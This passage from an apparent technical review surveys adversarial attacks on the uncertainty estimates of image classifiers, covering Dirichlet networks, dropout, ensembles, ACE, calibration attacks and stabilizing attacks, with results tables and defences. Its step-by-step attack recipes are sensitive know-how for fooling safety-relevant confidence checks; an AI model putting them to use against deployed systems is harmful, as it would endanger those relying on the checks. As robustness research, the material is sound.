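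With more than two classes, entropy can also fall without any gain in confidence. For example, changing the probabilities from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 lowers entropy from 1.04 to 0.69 nats, but the highest probability stays at 0.5. Zeng and colleagues' objective suits their alarm, which rejects a prediction when its highest probability is below 0.9. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method rejected, with budgets of 0.1 for the letters and 0.016 for the house numbers.

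| Method | Letters, before | Letters, after | House numbers, before | House numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44 | 26 | 53 | 43 |
| DUQ | 98 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| DUE | 69 | 1 | 95 | 81 |
| SNGP | 80 | 17 | 90 | 2 |

The attack budgets were one third and one half of those that Feng and colleagues later used. Even so, the attack raised the share of house-number images for which SNGP gave an answer from 10% to 98%. In one example, it raised DUE's confidence that a picture of the digit 4 showed an airplane from about 50% to above 90%.

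Unlike ASA, these figures show what a user with a fixed threshold would experience. But Zeng and colleagues tested only unfamiliar images and don't report how many familiar ones each method rejected. A detector that rejects every house number could therefore be excellent or could be rejecting nearly every image it is given.

The ensemble results are also hard to interpret, because Zeng and colleagues used a one-step attack on the ensembles and a ten-step attack on the other methods. They chose one step to match the attack they had used to train some of the ensembles adversarially. One of these adversarially trained ensembles rejected 98% of the house numbers before the attack and 90% after it. Zeng and colleagues report the ordinary ensemble's rejection rate after the attack as 43% in one place and 39% in another.

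### Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, studied a cheaper alternative to BNNs. Their networks have fixed weights and run only once per image, but they output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class, and the network predicts

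$$\bar{p}_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

The total $\alpha_0$ works roughly like a count of relevant training examples. With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a prediction of 50%. With (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which suits an unfamiliar image. With (50, 50), the probability is almost certainly close to 0.5, which suits a familiar but ambiguous image. The spread of the distribution replaces the disagreement among a BNN's weight samples. Its differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities, is 0 for (1, 1) and about −1.58 for (50, 50).

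Kopetzki and colleagues used PGD to lower this differential entropy for unfamiliar images, such as pictures of house numbers. This typically raises $\alpha_0$, as though the training data had contained many similar pictures. They tested PostNet, which estimates the density of the training data; PriorNet, which trains on some unfamiliar images to learn high uncertainty; DDNet, which imitates an ensemble; and EvNet, which uses a modified training loss.

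They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the class the detector is looking for, and recall is the share of that class that it flags. If the class makes up a share $\pi$ of the test set, random guessing scores $\pi$ and a completely inverted ranking scores

$$1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln(1-\pi)$$

The standard test sets have 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which are the familiar ones, and 26,032 house numbers. If the familiar images are the class to find, guessing scores 27.8%, and ranking every house number as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 image scores 15.4%. The resemblance to the lower limit of ASA is a coincidence. The table gives the scores in per cent for attacks that perturbed only the house numbers, with budgets in the $\ell_2$ norm.

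| Model | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 60.5 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 40.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 72.0 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 58.2 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 21.0 |

PriorNet's and DDNet's lowest scores match the calculated minimum, so both models were as wrong as they could be. The budgets are not large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.009, less than a third of the 8/255 in Feng and colleagues' test. Three of the four models already did worse than guessing at a budget of 0.5.

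Kopetzki and colleagues also reversed the attack, raising the uncertainty of the familiar photographs and leaving the house numbers unchanged. This was about as effective, with scores falling to between 17.9% and 28.9% at a budget of 0.5. An attacker can thus defeat this kind of detector with either attack, though Feng and colleagues tried only one.

As a defence, Kopetzki and colleagues recommend median smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the median of their uncertainties. A small perturbation can shift this median by only a limited amount. They report that smoothing helped considerably more than adversarial training. *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (Charpentier, 2024) gives results for attacks on the familiar photographs. With a budget of 0.5, the smoothed models scored between 48.3% and 60.6%, with a guaranteed minimum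 between 30.7% and 31.7%. If the two kinds of image were equally common in the test set, complete inversion would score 30.7%, so the guarantee was almost worthless, and smoothing raised detection from worse than guessing to roughly the level of guessing or slightly better.

### When a larger budget seems to weaken the attack

An ideal attacker can never do worse with a larger budget, because it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. But in both studies, some attacks did worse with a larger budget.

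In Zeng and colleagues' test on house numbers, the ordinary ensemble rejected 53% of the images before the attack. It rejected 39% with an attack budget of 0.016, 59% with 0.031 and 76% with 0.063. They suggest that the best budget differs between datasets, but it is more likely that the one-step attack overshot regions of low uncertainty. A ten-step attack on DUQ reduced its rejection rate from 100% to 4% at the largest budget.

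Kopetzki and colleagues found the same pattern for PostNet on a table of measurements from electric motors. Its score fell from 74.5% without an attack to 32.1% with a budget of 0.5, then rose to 99.4% with a budget of 4. They think PostNet's density estimate works better on such data, which may well be true. But an attacker with a budget of 4 can still use the damaging perturbations of size 0.5, so the 99.4% is evidence that this search failed to find them.

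DUE's apparent resistance on house numbers may also be misleading. Its rejection rate was 81%, 80% and 82% as the budget quadrupled. Robustness normally falls eventually as the budget grows, so the flat result could mean that the gradients were uninformative. Zeng and colleagues didn't try an attack without gradients, which could have shown whether this was the case.

### Who was first

Feng and colleagues write in their introduction that they are the first to demonstrate this failure, and that nobody had previously considered adversarial attacks on semantic shift detection, their name for the task. The broader claim is wrong. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, had already perturbed unfamiliar images to get past detectors built on ordinary networks. Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the uncertainty itself in a 2020 preprint, and Zeng and colleagues did so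 in 2022.

In their appendix, Feng and colleagues cite all three and narrow the claim to Bayesian methods. They describe the earlier work as about deterministic models, though they note that Zeng and colleagues attacked ensembles and Gaussian processes. That description is hard to defend, since a Gaussian process is a Bayesian model. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit Grosse and colleagues' attack on a Gaussian process as the first on Bayesian detection of adversarial examples. By the same standard, Zeng and colleagues used this kind of attack on a Bayesian model before Feng and colleagues did.

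Ledda and colleagues had also attacked the uncertainty of dropout networks in 2023, so the 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues, which does not cite them, does not contain the first direct attack on a BNN's uncertainty. It may still have been the first to test whether BNNs trained with HMC, mean-field or function-space inference can recognise unfamiliar images under attack. The test was useful because earlier results had left open whether a better posterior would help. Attacks designed for both the predictions and the uncertainty of Bayesian models were still rare in 2025, according to *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*.

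### Would anyone attack this way?

An attacker may have little reason to make a digit classifier confident about a picture of a shoe, since an attacker who controls the input could often start from a familiar image instead. Unfamiliar inputs usually arrive by accident, through bad weather, a faulty sensor or a mislabelled file, and nobody has altered them to look familiar.

Zeng and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in extreme weather. The road looks unlike anything in the training data, so the car's vision system should report high uncertainty, and an attacker alters the camera images to lower it. The attacker must know the network in detail and alter the images as the car records them. Someone with that much access could also attack the car in clear weather, but bad weather makes the attack somewhat easier because the network is already likely to make mistakes and the attacker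 only has to suppress the warning.

Sehwag and colleagues have a stronger answer, because they tried such attacks on practical systems. They fooled Clarifai's commercial content moderation service and used physical objects to fool traffic sign classifiers. Someone who uploads a picture or puts up a sign can choose an image that doesn't resemble the training data.

Starting from an unfamiliar image can even help the attacker. Against networks with defences such as adversarial training, Sehwag and colleagues produced the class they wanted up to four times as often from unfamiliar images as from familiar ones. Those defences protect images close to the training images, and unfamiliar images are further away. Detectors that caught about 85% of unmodified unfamiliar images missed up to 99.8% of the perturbed ones. None of these systems was a BNN, so the results show that attackers could have a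 motive, but the evidence that BNNs are vulnerable comes from laboratory experiments.

Kopetzki and colleagues give the more general reason that an attack measures the worst case. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, random noise of about the same size as the attack lowered ASA by less than one point in every test, and sometimes raised it. The scores without an attack are the better guide if unfamiliar images arrive only by accident, while the PGD scores are better if someone can choose and alter the images.

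## Corrupting confidence without changing any label

An unfamiliar image has no correct label, so an attacker can change only how sure the network is about it. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) also changed only the network's confidence, but on ordinary photographs, where they could have changed the label too. Their Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) makes a network less confident where it is right and more confident where it is wrong, without changing any predicted class. They credit Kopetzki and colleagues with a similar attack on Dirichlet networks, but ACE works with most common ways of estimating uncertainty.

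### How ACE works

Let $\kappa(x)$ be the network's confidence in its prediction for input $x$. For an ordinary network this is usually the highest class probability, known as the softmax score. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the predicted class and $y$ the true one. ACE looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ s\,\kappa(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{y}(x+\delta) = \hat{y}(x)$$

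where $s$ is 1 if the prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong. The search takes a single step, much like FGSM:

1. Ask the network for its predicted class and compare it with the true label.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence in that class with respect to the pixels, and keep only the signs.
3. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$, against the gradient if the prediction is right and along it if the prediction is wrong.
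4. If the predicted class has changed, halve $\epsilon$ and try again from the original image. After 15 failures, leave the image alone.

In the white-box version, the attacker computes the gradient from the attacked network. In the black-box version, the attacker computes it from other networks they have trained or downloaded and needs only the attacked network's predicted class, so hiding the confidence scores from users doesn't prevent the attack.

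ACE can work with smaller perturbations than an attack on the label because no image has to cross a decision boundary. It can also succeed partially. Once a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a right one, no threshold can accept the right one and reject the wrong one.

### Ten predictions before and after

Suppose a network sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs and gets eight right. Suppose also that a full step can shift the log-odds of a prediction, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 3, and that halving the step halves the shift.

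| Photograph | Prediction | Confidence before | Step used | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.990 | Full | 0.83 |
| 2 | Right | 0.985 | Full | 0.77 |
| 3 | Right | 0.978 | Full | 0.69 |
| 4 | Right | 0.968 | Full | 0.60 |
| 5 | Right | 0.943 | Half | 0.79 |
| 6 | Right | 0.917 | Half | 0.71 |
| 7 | Right | 0.881 | Half | 0.62 |
| 8 | Right | 0.802 | Quarter | 0.66 |
| 9 | Wrong | 0.731 | Full | 0.98 |
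| 10 | Wrong | 0.646 | Full | 0.97 |

A full step would have flipped the labels of photographs 5 to 8, so ACE used a smaller one. Accuracy is 80% both before and after the attack. But rejecting the two least confident predictions now removes photographs 4 and 7 instead of the two errors, so accuracy on the other eight is 75% instead of 100%. The two most confident predictions, which were correct before the attack, are now both wrong.

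### Risk–coverage curves

Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage with a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The selective accuracy curve shows the same information using the share of inputs rejected (one minus coverage) and the accuracy on the rest (one minus risk). In one of their examples, a network with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a risk of 5% at full coverage and 0.5% at 80% coverage.

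The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so it equals one minus the average selective accuracy, apart from small differences in how people compute the two. In the ten-photograph example, the AURC rises from 3% to 49%.

The network's accuracy limits how far the AURC can rise. If a share $e$ of the predictions is wrong and the attacker moves all of them to the top of the confidence ranking, the AURC is $e\,(1 - \ln e)$, by the same calculation as for the limits of average selective accuracy. Uninformative confidence scores give an AURC of about $e$.

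### How little it takes

The main experiments used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the AURC in per cent for black-box attacks with three budgets, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns are calculated from each network's error rate. The gradients came from ten ResNet50 networks, except where the table lists another source for the ensemble.

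| Target | No attack | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | Uninformative | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 43.7 | 45.7 | 24.0 | 58.2 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 22.3 | 55.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 22.9 | 56.6 |
| VGG16 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 29.8 | 26.5 | 61.7 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout | 9.5 | 10.4 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 63.9 |
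| VGG16 with dropout | 8.6 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 62.1 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, gradients from ResNet50s | 6.4 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 38.1 | 22.4 | 55.9 |
| Same ensemble, gradients from other designs | 6.4 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 29.1 | 22.4 | 55.9 |

An attack budget of 0.005, about a sixth of the 8/255 that Feng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, at least doubled the AURC of every target. It made confidence worse than uninformative only for ResNet50 and for the ResNet50 ensemble attacked with gradients from the same architecture. Those gradients raised the ensemble's AURC to 27.9%, while gradients from EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG raised it to 18.2%.

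White-box access made the attack much stronger. With a budget of 0.005, nearly all of EfficientNetB0's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. The network misclassifies 22.3% of the images, so the attack had moved almost all of its errors to the top of the confidence ranking.

The smallest budgets work only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers to the network. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels, which are 0.0039 apart on this scale, so a change of 0.0005 rounds back to the original level. A change of 0.005 is a little more than one level and remains after rounding.

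ACE also did less damage than it could have with the large budget of 0.05. It kept halving steps that flipped labels, so on average it used only about half the budget. For VGG16 at coverages above 60%, a budget of 0.005 did more harm than one of 0.05. A single large step can overshoot, as it did in the tests of Zeng and colleagues, and Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using many small steps instead.

### Dropout, ensembles and a network trained to abstain

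Five of the nine rows in the table describe ordinary, non-Bayesian networks, and researchers dispute whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. Galil and El-Yaniv tested only one standard BNN approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, and measured its uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction.

Black-box ACE made dropout's uncertainty nearly useless but did not invert it. At the largest budget, the AURC was 27.5% for MobileNetV2 and 26.1% for VGG16, both just below the uninformative level. The same networks without dropout had AURCs of 31.8% and 29.8%, but they used the softmax score instead of entropy, so dropout may not account for the whole difference. Using 30 passes instead of 10 made almost no difference.

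With white-box access, Galil and El-Yaniv attacked dropout networks in two ways. The direct attack followed the gradient of the entropy over several dropout passes. The indirect attack turned dropout off and followed the gradient of the single network's softmax score. The direct attack was slightly more harmful at small budgets, but the indirect one was much more harmful at larger budgets, and did about as much damage as ACE did to networks without dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv think the softmax score gives the attacker a better measure of the distance to the decision boundary. Dropout's apparent advantage in the black-box test is therefore weak evidence that it resists these attacks.

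In the dropout tests, accuracy changed by up to 0.14 percentage points because a dropout network can give the same input different labels on different runs. Anyone attacking a BNN faces this problem when checking that the label has stayed the same.

Deep ensembles were more robust than single networks, and larger ensembles more robust than smaller ones, but a white-box attack with a budget of 0.005 still raised their AURC about eightfold. An eightfold rise would bring the AURC of the five-network ensemble in the table to about 51%, close to the worst possible value of 55.9%.

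SelectiveNet is an ordinary network with an extra output that learns during training which inputs to reject. Galil and El-Yaniv trained two versions on CIFAR-10 and measured the risk at a fixed coverage, before and after white-box attacks with a budget of 0.005.

| Version | Coverage | Risk before | Attack on the rejection output | Attack on the softmax score | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
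| ResNet18 | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% | 7.98% |
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% | 8.30% |

The last column is the network's overall error rate divided by its coverage, which is the risk if the system accepts every error. Before the attack, the VGG16 version rejected about 92% of its errors. After the attack on the softmax score, it accepted nearly all of them. This happened even though its rejection output was built only for this task and the attack did not target that output directly.

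ACE does not require fixed weights, so it could also target a BNN trained with HMC or variational inference, but Galil and El-Yaniv did not test either.

### What an accuracy test can see

ACE keeps every predicted class the same, so it does not change any score computed from labels alone, including accuracy, per-class error rates and the confusion matrix. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which demonstrates related attacks on confidence, also warns that monitoring accuracy alone does not detect them. High robust accuracy is not a substitute for testing confidence either. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found that networks with higher robust accuracy did not reliably have better risk–coverage curves under attack.

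Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender raises the model's confidence in cases where it wrongly predicts repayment. The lender monitors accuracy, which does not fall because the predicted labels stay the same.

The attack would be easier to detect than the example suggests. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it observes the error rate among accepted predictions, which ACE increases. The lender would notice, though perhaps only after months of defaults. Anyone who has the true labels needed to monitor accuracy can also plot a risk–coverage curve, which would reveal the attack.

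### Knowing which answers are wrong

The main objection to ACE is that the attacker must know the true labels. An attacker who knows which of a network's answers are wrong already has better information than the network. Galil and El-Yaniv accept that this is a weakness for large-scale attacks.

It matters less to an attacker with a single input. Someone who files a fraudulent insurance claim knows it is fraudulent. If the insurer's model wrongly accepts the claim but with too little confidence to skip a human check, the fraudster only has to raise the model's confidence.

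For a large attack, a second model could supply approximate labels. The attacker would raise the network's confidence where the two models disagree and lower it where they agree. Suppose the network is right on 80 of 100 images and the attacker's model is right on 90, with independent errors. They disagree on 8 images that the network classified correctly and on 18 to 20 that it got wrong, depending on whether they ever choose the same wrong class. About 70% of the predictions with raised confidence would then be errors, compared with a possible 100% using true labels. That would still ruin a system that relies on the network's most confident answers. In practice the attack would probably be weaker, because networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. In those cases the attacker would lower the network's confidence in a wrong answer, which helps the user.

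Some attacks don't depend on which answers are right. In the loan example, an attacker could raise confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "reject" using only the predicted class. The attacks by Ledda and colleagues also need no true labels, because they push the uncertainty of every input in the same direction.

The attacker could be the company that runs the model. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, shows that a dishonest operator can raise a model's uncertainty for chosen groups of users, so that the system denies them service while its overall performance stays strong. The operator changes the model and needs no adversarial images. The thesis proposes audits to check that the reported confidence is genuine.

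### Calibration attacks

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total.

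Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four ways to increase this error while keeping the label fixed:

- The under-confidence attack shrinks the gap between the predicted class's probability and that of the runner-up.
- The over-confidence attack pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, like ACE, and is the only one of the four that needs true labels.
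- The random confidence attack picks a random target for each input and moves the confidence towards it.

For a network with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, the maximum miscalibration attack could at best give every right answer a confidence of $1/K$ and every wrong answer a confidence of 1. The ECE would then be $q(1 - 1/K) + (1-q) = 1 - q/K$, or about 99% for a network with 88.1% accuracy on 100 classes.

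None of the attacked networks was Bayesian. The table gives the ECE in per cent for ResNet-50 under black-box attacks with a budget of 0.05.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Under-confidence | 54.0 | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Over-confidence | 12.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6 | 39.7 | 41.9 |
| Random confidence | 55.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 |

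These attacks add random square patches of noise to an image and keep those that advance the attack without changing the label. Unlike black-box ACE, they require access to the network's confidence scores. On CIFAR-100, the under-confidence attack took a median of 43 queries per image. White-box attacks did less damage here, and the maximum miscalibration version reached an ECE of 18.7%. Obadinma and colleagues suspect that the strongest gradient steps would have flipped the label, so the attack could not use them.

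Lowering confidence from 90% by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it by about the same amount took 36.5. Log-odds may explain the difference, since they change by 2.4 between 90% and 99% but by only 0.8 between 90% and 80%.

Calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the over-confidence attack may do harm that the table doesn't show. On Caltech-101 the attack even improved calibration, because the network had been slightly under-confident. A network that is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 80% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help decide which predictions to reject. An attack that lowers every confidence without changing their order can ruin calibration, but it doesn't change the risk–coverage curve. ECE results therefore can't replace the curves that Galil and El-Yaniv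 plotted.

The closest thing to a BNN in the study was a pair of different image networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, whose predictions were averaged. Obadinma and colleagues made under-confident images using the transformer alone and gave them to the pair. With white-box images, the pair's average confidence fell from 92.0% to 63.7%, but its ECE was only 4.8%. Average accuracy and average confidence can't differ by more than the ECE, so accuracy must have fallen to 68.5% or lower. The attack therefore changed some of the pair's labels, even though it kept the transformer's fixed. An attacker who uses a single network to attack a BNN would likewise have to check that the labels given by the BNN's average prediction stay the same.

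### Two defences against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues proposed two defences. Calibration Attack Adversarial Training trains the network on images altered to make it under-confident or over-confident without changing its predicted labels. Compression Scaling requires no training and compresses all confidence scores into a high range. It is based on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and confident, so the main harm is lowered confidence. For example, mapping the range from 0 to 1 evenly onto 0.8 to 1 raises a confidence of 50% to 90%.

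The table gives the ECE in per cent for ResNet-50 under the maximum miscalibration attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 39.7 | 41.9 |
| Calibration Attack Adversarial Training | 50.4 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Compression Scaling | 21.8 | 6.5 | 9.7 |

The special training helped only modestly, and ordinary adversarial training gave lower errors on all three datasets. Compression Scaling did much better by this measure, but it raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. It also keeps predictions in the same order, so an error the attack has moved to the top of the ranking stays there, and the risk–coverage curve doesn't improve. Its low ECE also depends on the networks' high accuracy, since a network that is right only 60% of the time would become badly over-confident.

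*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* gives a mathematical limit on how bad calibration can become within a given attack budget. It also introduces a form of training on calibration attacks that can improve this limit. The limit doesn't depend on how well a particular attack searches, but it covers calibration, not the order in which a system rejects its predictions.

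## Attacks on uncertainty alone, whether or not the prediction is right

ACE requires the attacker to know which predictions are right, and it keeps every predicted label the same. Ledda and colleagues' attacks instead push the uncertainty of every input in one chosen direction, and the label may change. The attacker doesn't need to know the right answer, such as the correct reading of a scan or the number of people in a crowd.

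### What counts as a wrong uncertainty estimate

Uncertainty has no ground truth, so an attack in this threat model succeeds when it breaks the statistical link between uncertainty and error. It can do this in two ways.

An over-confidence attack damages the system's integrity by making it accept inputs that it should have stopped. The attack is harmful mainly when the prediction is wrong or the input is out-of-distribution, since raising confidence in a correct prediction does no damage. In the crowd-counting example, the system might give its count with a 95% confidence interval, and an attacker could narrow the interval so that officers trust a count that is far too low.

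An under-confidence attack damages availability, because people can no longer use the system's answers. It also wastes time and lets errors through. Suppose a system outlines tumours in 1,000 scans a day and gets 20 of them wrong. It normally flags 40 scans, including 15 of the errors, and the doctors have time to check 50. If an attacker pushes the uncertainty of all 1,000 scans above the flagging threshold and the doctors choose 50 at random, they will find one error on average instead of 15.

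An attack that moves every uncertainty estimate in the same direction can still leave wrong answers ranked as less certain than right ones. Suppose a network gives two right answers confidences of 0.99 and 0.95, and two wrong answers 0.70 and 0.60. An over-confidence attack that adds 3 to the log-odds of each raises them to 0.9995, 0.997, 0.979 and 0.968. A system with a fixed threshold of 0.9 now accepts both wrong answers, but the order is unchanged, and a threshold of 0.99 would still reject them. The ranking fails only if the attack shifts some estimates further than others, or if the attacker perturbs only some of the inputs.

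### Three over-confidence attacks

The **minimum variance attack** targets the disagreement among the weight samples. If $U$ is the variance that Feinman and colleagues used as an alarm, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ln U(x+\delta)$$

Ledda and colleagues minimised the logarithm of the variance because this worked better in their tests than minimising the variance itself. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the sign of any gradient component, so the improvement presumably came from avoiding rounding errors.

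The **auto-target attack** pushes the average prediction $\bar p$ towards the most probable wrong class $c$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\ln \bar p_c(x+\delta)$$

The idea comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, although they added up a separate loss for each copy of the network instead of averaging the predictions first.

The **stabilizing attack** uses the same loss but replaces $c$ with the class $\hat y$ that the network already predicts:

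$$\min_{\delta}\ -\ln \bar p_{\hat y}(x+\delta)$$

Zeng and colleagues had used this loss on unfamiliar images. It doesn't require the true label, and raising the probability of the top class should leave the prediction unchanged. The auto-target and stabilizing attacks differ only on images that the network classifies correctly, because on a misclassified image the most probable wrong class is the predicted one.

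### Why the indirect attack can work better

The stabilizing attack can lower uncertainty where a direct attack stalls, even though its objective does not include uncertainty. An entropy attack stalls when two classes are tied, which can happen on unfamiliar images, and a variance attack can also stall at such a tie.

Suppose two weight samples give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a perturbation raises the log-odds of both by the same small amount. The average starts at 0.5, so the entropy doesn't change at first. Both probabilities rise at the same initial rate, so the gap between them, and therefore the variance, doesn't change at first either, and only the stabilizing loss falls. If the attacker raises the log-odds by 6 in total, the probabilities become 0.9997 and 0.978, and the variance drops from 0.16 to about 0.0001.

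An exact tie is rare, and all three objectives have a slope once the search leaves it. Dropout makes the problem more common because each step uses a new random set of weight samples. Near a tie, one set may favour the first class and the next set the second, so an entropy attack can push the image back and forth. An attack that chooses its class at the start always pushes the same way.

Low variance also doesn't guarantee low total uncertainty. The minimum variance attack could stop at an image for which every sample gives the two classes equal probability, and an entropy-based alarm would still reject it. The stabilizing attack lowers both variance and entropy.

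### The cost of changing the label first

The auto-target attack has to move a correctly classified image across the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. The table shows the effect of each attack as it shifts the log-odds further, with total uncertainty in nats.

| Shift in log-odds | Auto-target: probability of correct class | Auto-target: uncertainty | Stabilizing: probability of correct class | Stabilizing: uncertainty |
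|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.95 | 0.199 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.487 | 0.988 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.693 | 0.997 | 0.018 |
| 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.463 | 0.9994 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.183 | 0.9999 | 0.001 |

The auto-target attack needs a shift of nearly 6 to return to the uncertainty it started with. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, PGD changed the label and raised the uncertainty even more than FGSM did. Those attacks may have ended soon after the label changed, before the uncertainty fell back to its starting level.

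The result also depends on which image the attacker keeps. An ordinary attack on the label counts any misclassified image as a success and saves it. In the table, an attacker who saves the first error gets an image with almost the highest possible uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues found that uncertainty rose at first and then fell under this rule, but fell steadily when they always saved the image with the lowest uncertainty.

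That second rule can return the original image with its correct label. If the attack in the table can shift the log-odds by only 4.5, the misclassified version has an uncertainty of 0.463 nats, above the original's 0.199, so the rule keeps the original. Ledda and colleagues recommend this choice to an attacker who cares only about uncertainty. But the rule means that the auto-target attack can hardly do worse than no attack, so part of the steady fall comes from the rule itself. An attacker who also needs a wrong label should keep the least uncertain of the misclassified images.

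### Raising the uncertainty

The 2023 paper defined under-confidence attacks but did not implement one. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, supplied a loss for $K$ classes:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x+\delta)$$

It is lowest when every class has the same probability, which is also where entropy is highest. The advantage over raising entropy directly is clearest for confident predictions. With two classes, let $z$ be the log-odds of the predicted class and $p$ its probability. The slopes with respect to $z$ are

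$$\text{entropy:}\;\; -z\,p\,(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{equal-probability loss:}\;\; p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At $p = 0.999$, the entropy slope is 0.007 and the other is 0.499. At $p = 0.999999$, the entropy slope is about 0.00001, while the other is still about 0.5. An attacker who uses the entropy could therefore get gradients that round to zero, as in the tests that Feng and colleagues corrected.

Raising uncertainty moves an image towards the decision boundary, and some images will cross it. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, followed the gradient of the dropout variance to make networks misclassify images. Combining this gradient with that of the ordinary loss raised the success rate from 82.6% to 85.4% on MNIST, from 82.9% to 89.9% on FashionMNIST and from 88.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who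 wants only to flood a hospital with uncertain scans may therefore lower accuracy by accident. A defender who monitors accuracy could then notice this attack, but not the stabilizing attack.

### Dropout and ensembles on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past a detector based on dropout variance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (2022) introduced an attack on uncertainty and a way to harden ensembles of dropout networks against it. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that only the 2023 paper had studied model uncertainty in the context of adversarial robustness, though that paper did compare several attacks on several methods under the same conditions.

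Ledda and colleagues used three sizes of ResNet. They trained some networks with dropout, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and added dropout to others only after training. Their deep ensembles consisted of five ordinary networks. The attacks took 150 PGD steps with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, using 30 dropout samples per step and 100 for the final measurement.

The stabilizing attack lowered variance and entropy more than the other two attacks did. Neither it nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy. The auto-target attack partly caught up as the budget grew, but at 8/255 it was still behind in some tests, including those on networks with dropout added after training. Those networks began with a higher variance, which was harder to bring to zero.

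The deep ensembles started with about the same uncertainty as the networks trained with dropout. At a budget of 8/255, however, every attack reduced the ensembles' variance to around $10^{-6}$, while the dropout networks' variance stayed around $10^{-4}$. Ledda and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust method in the study and that dropout tended to be the most robust.

### Unfamiliar photographs

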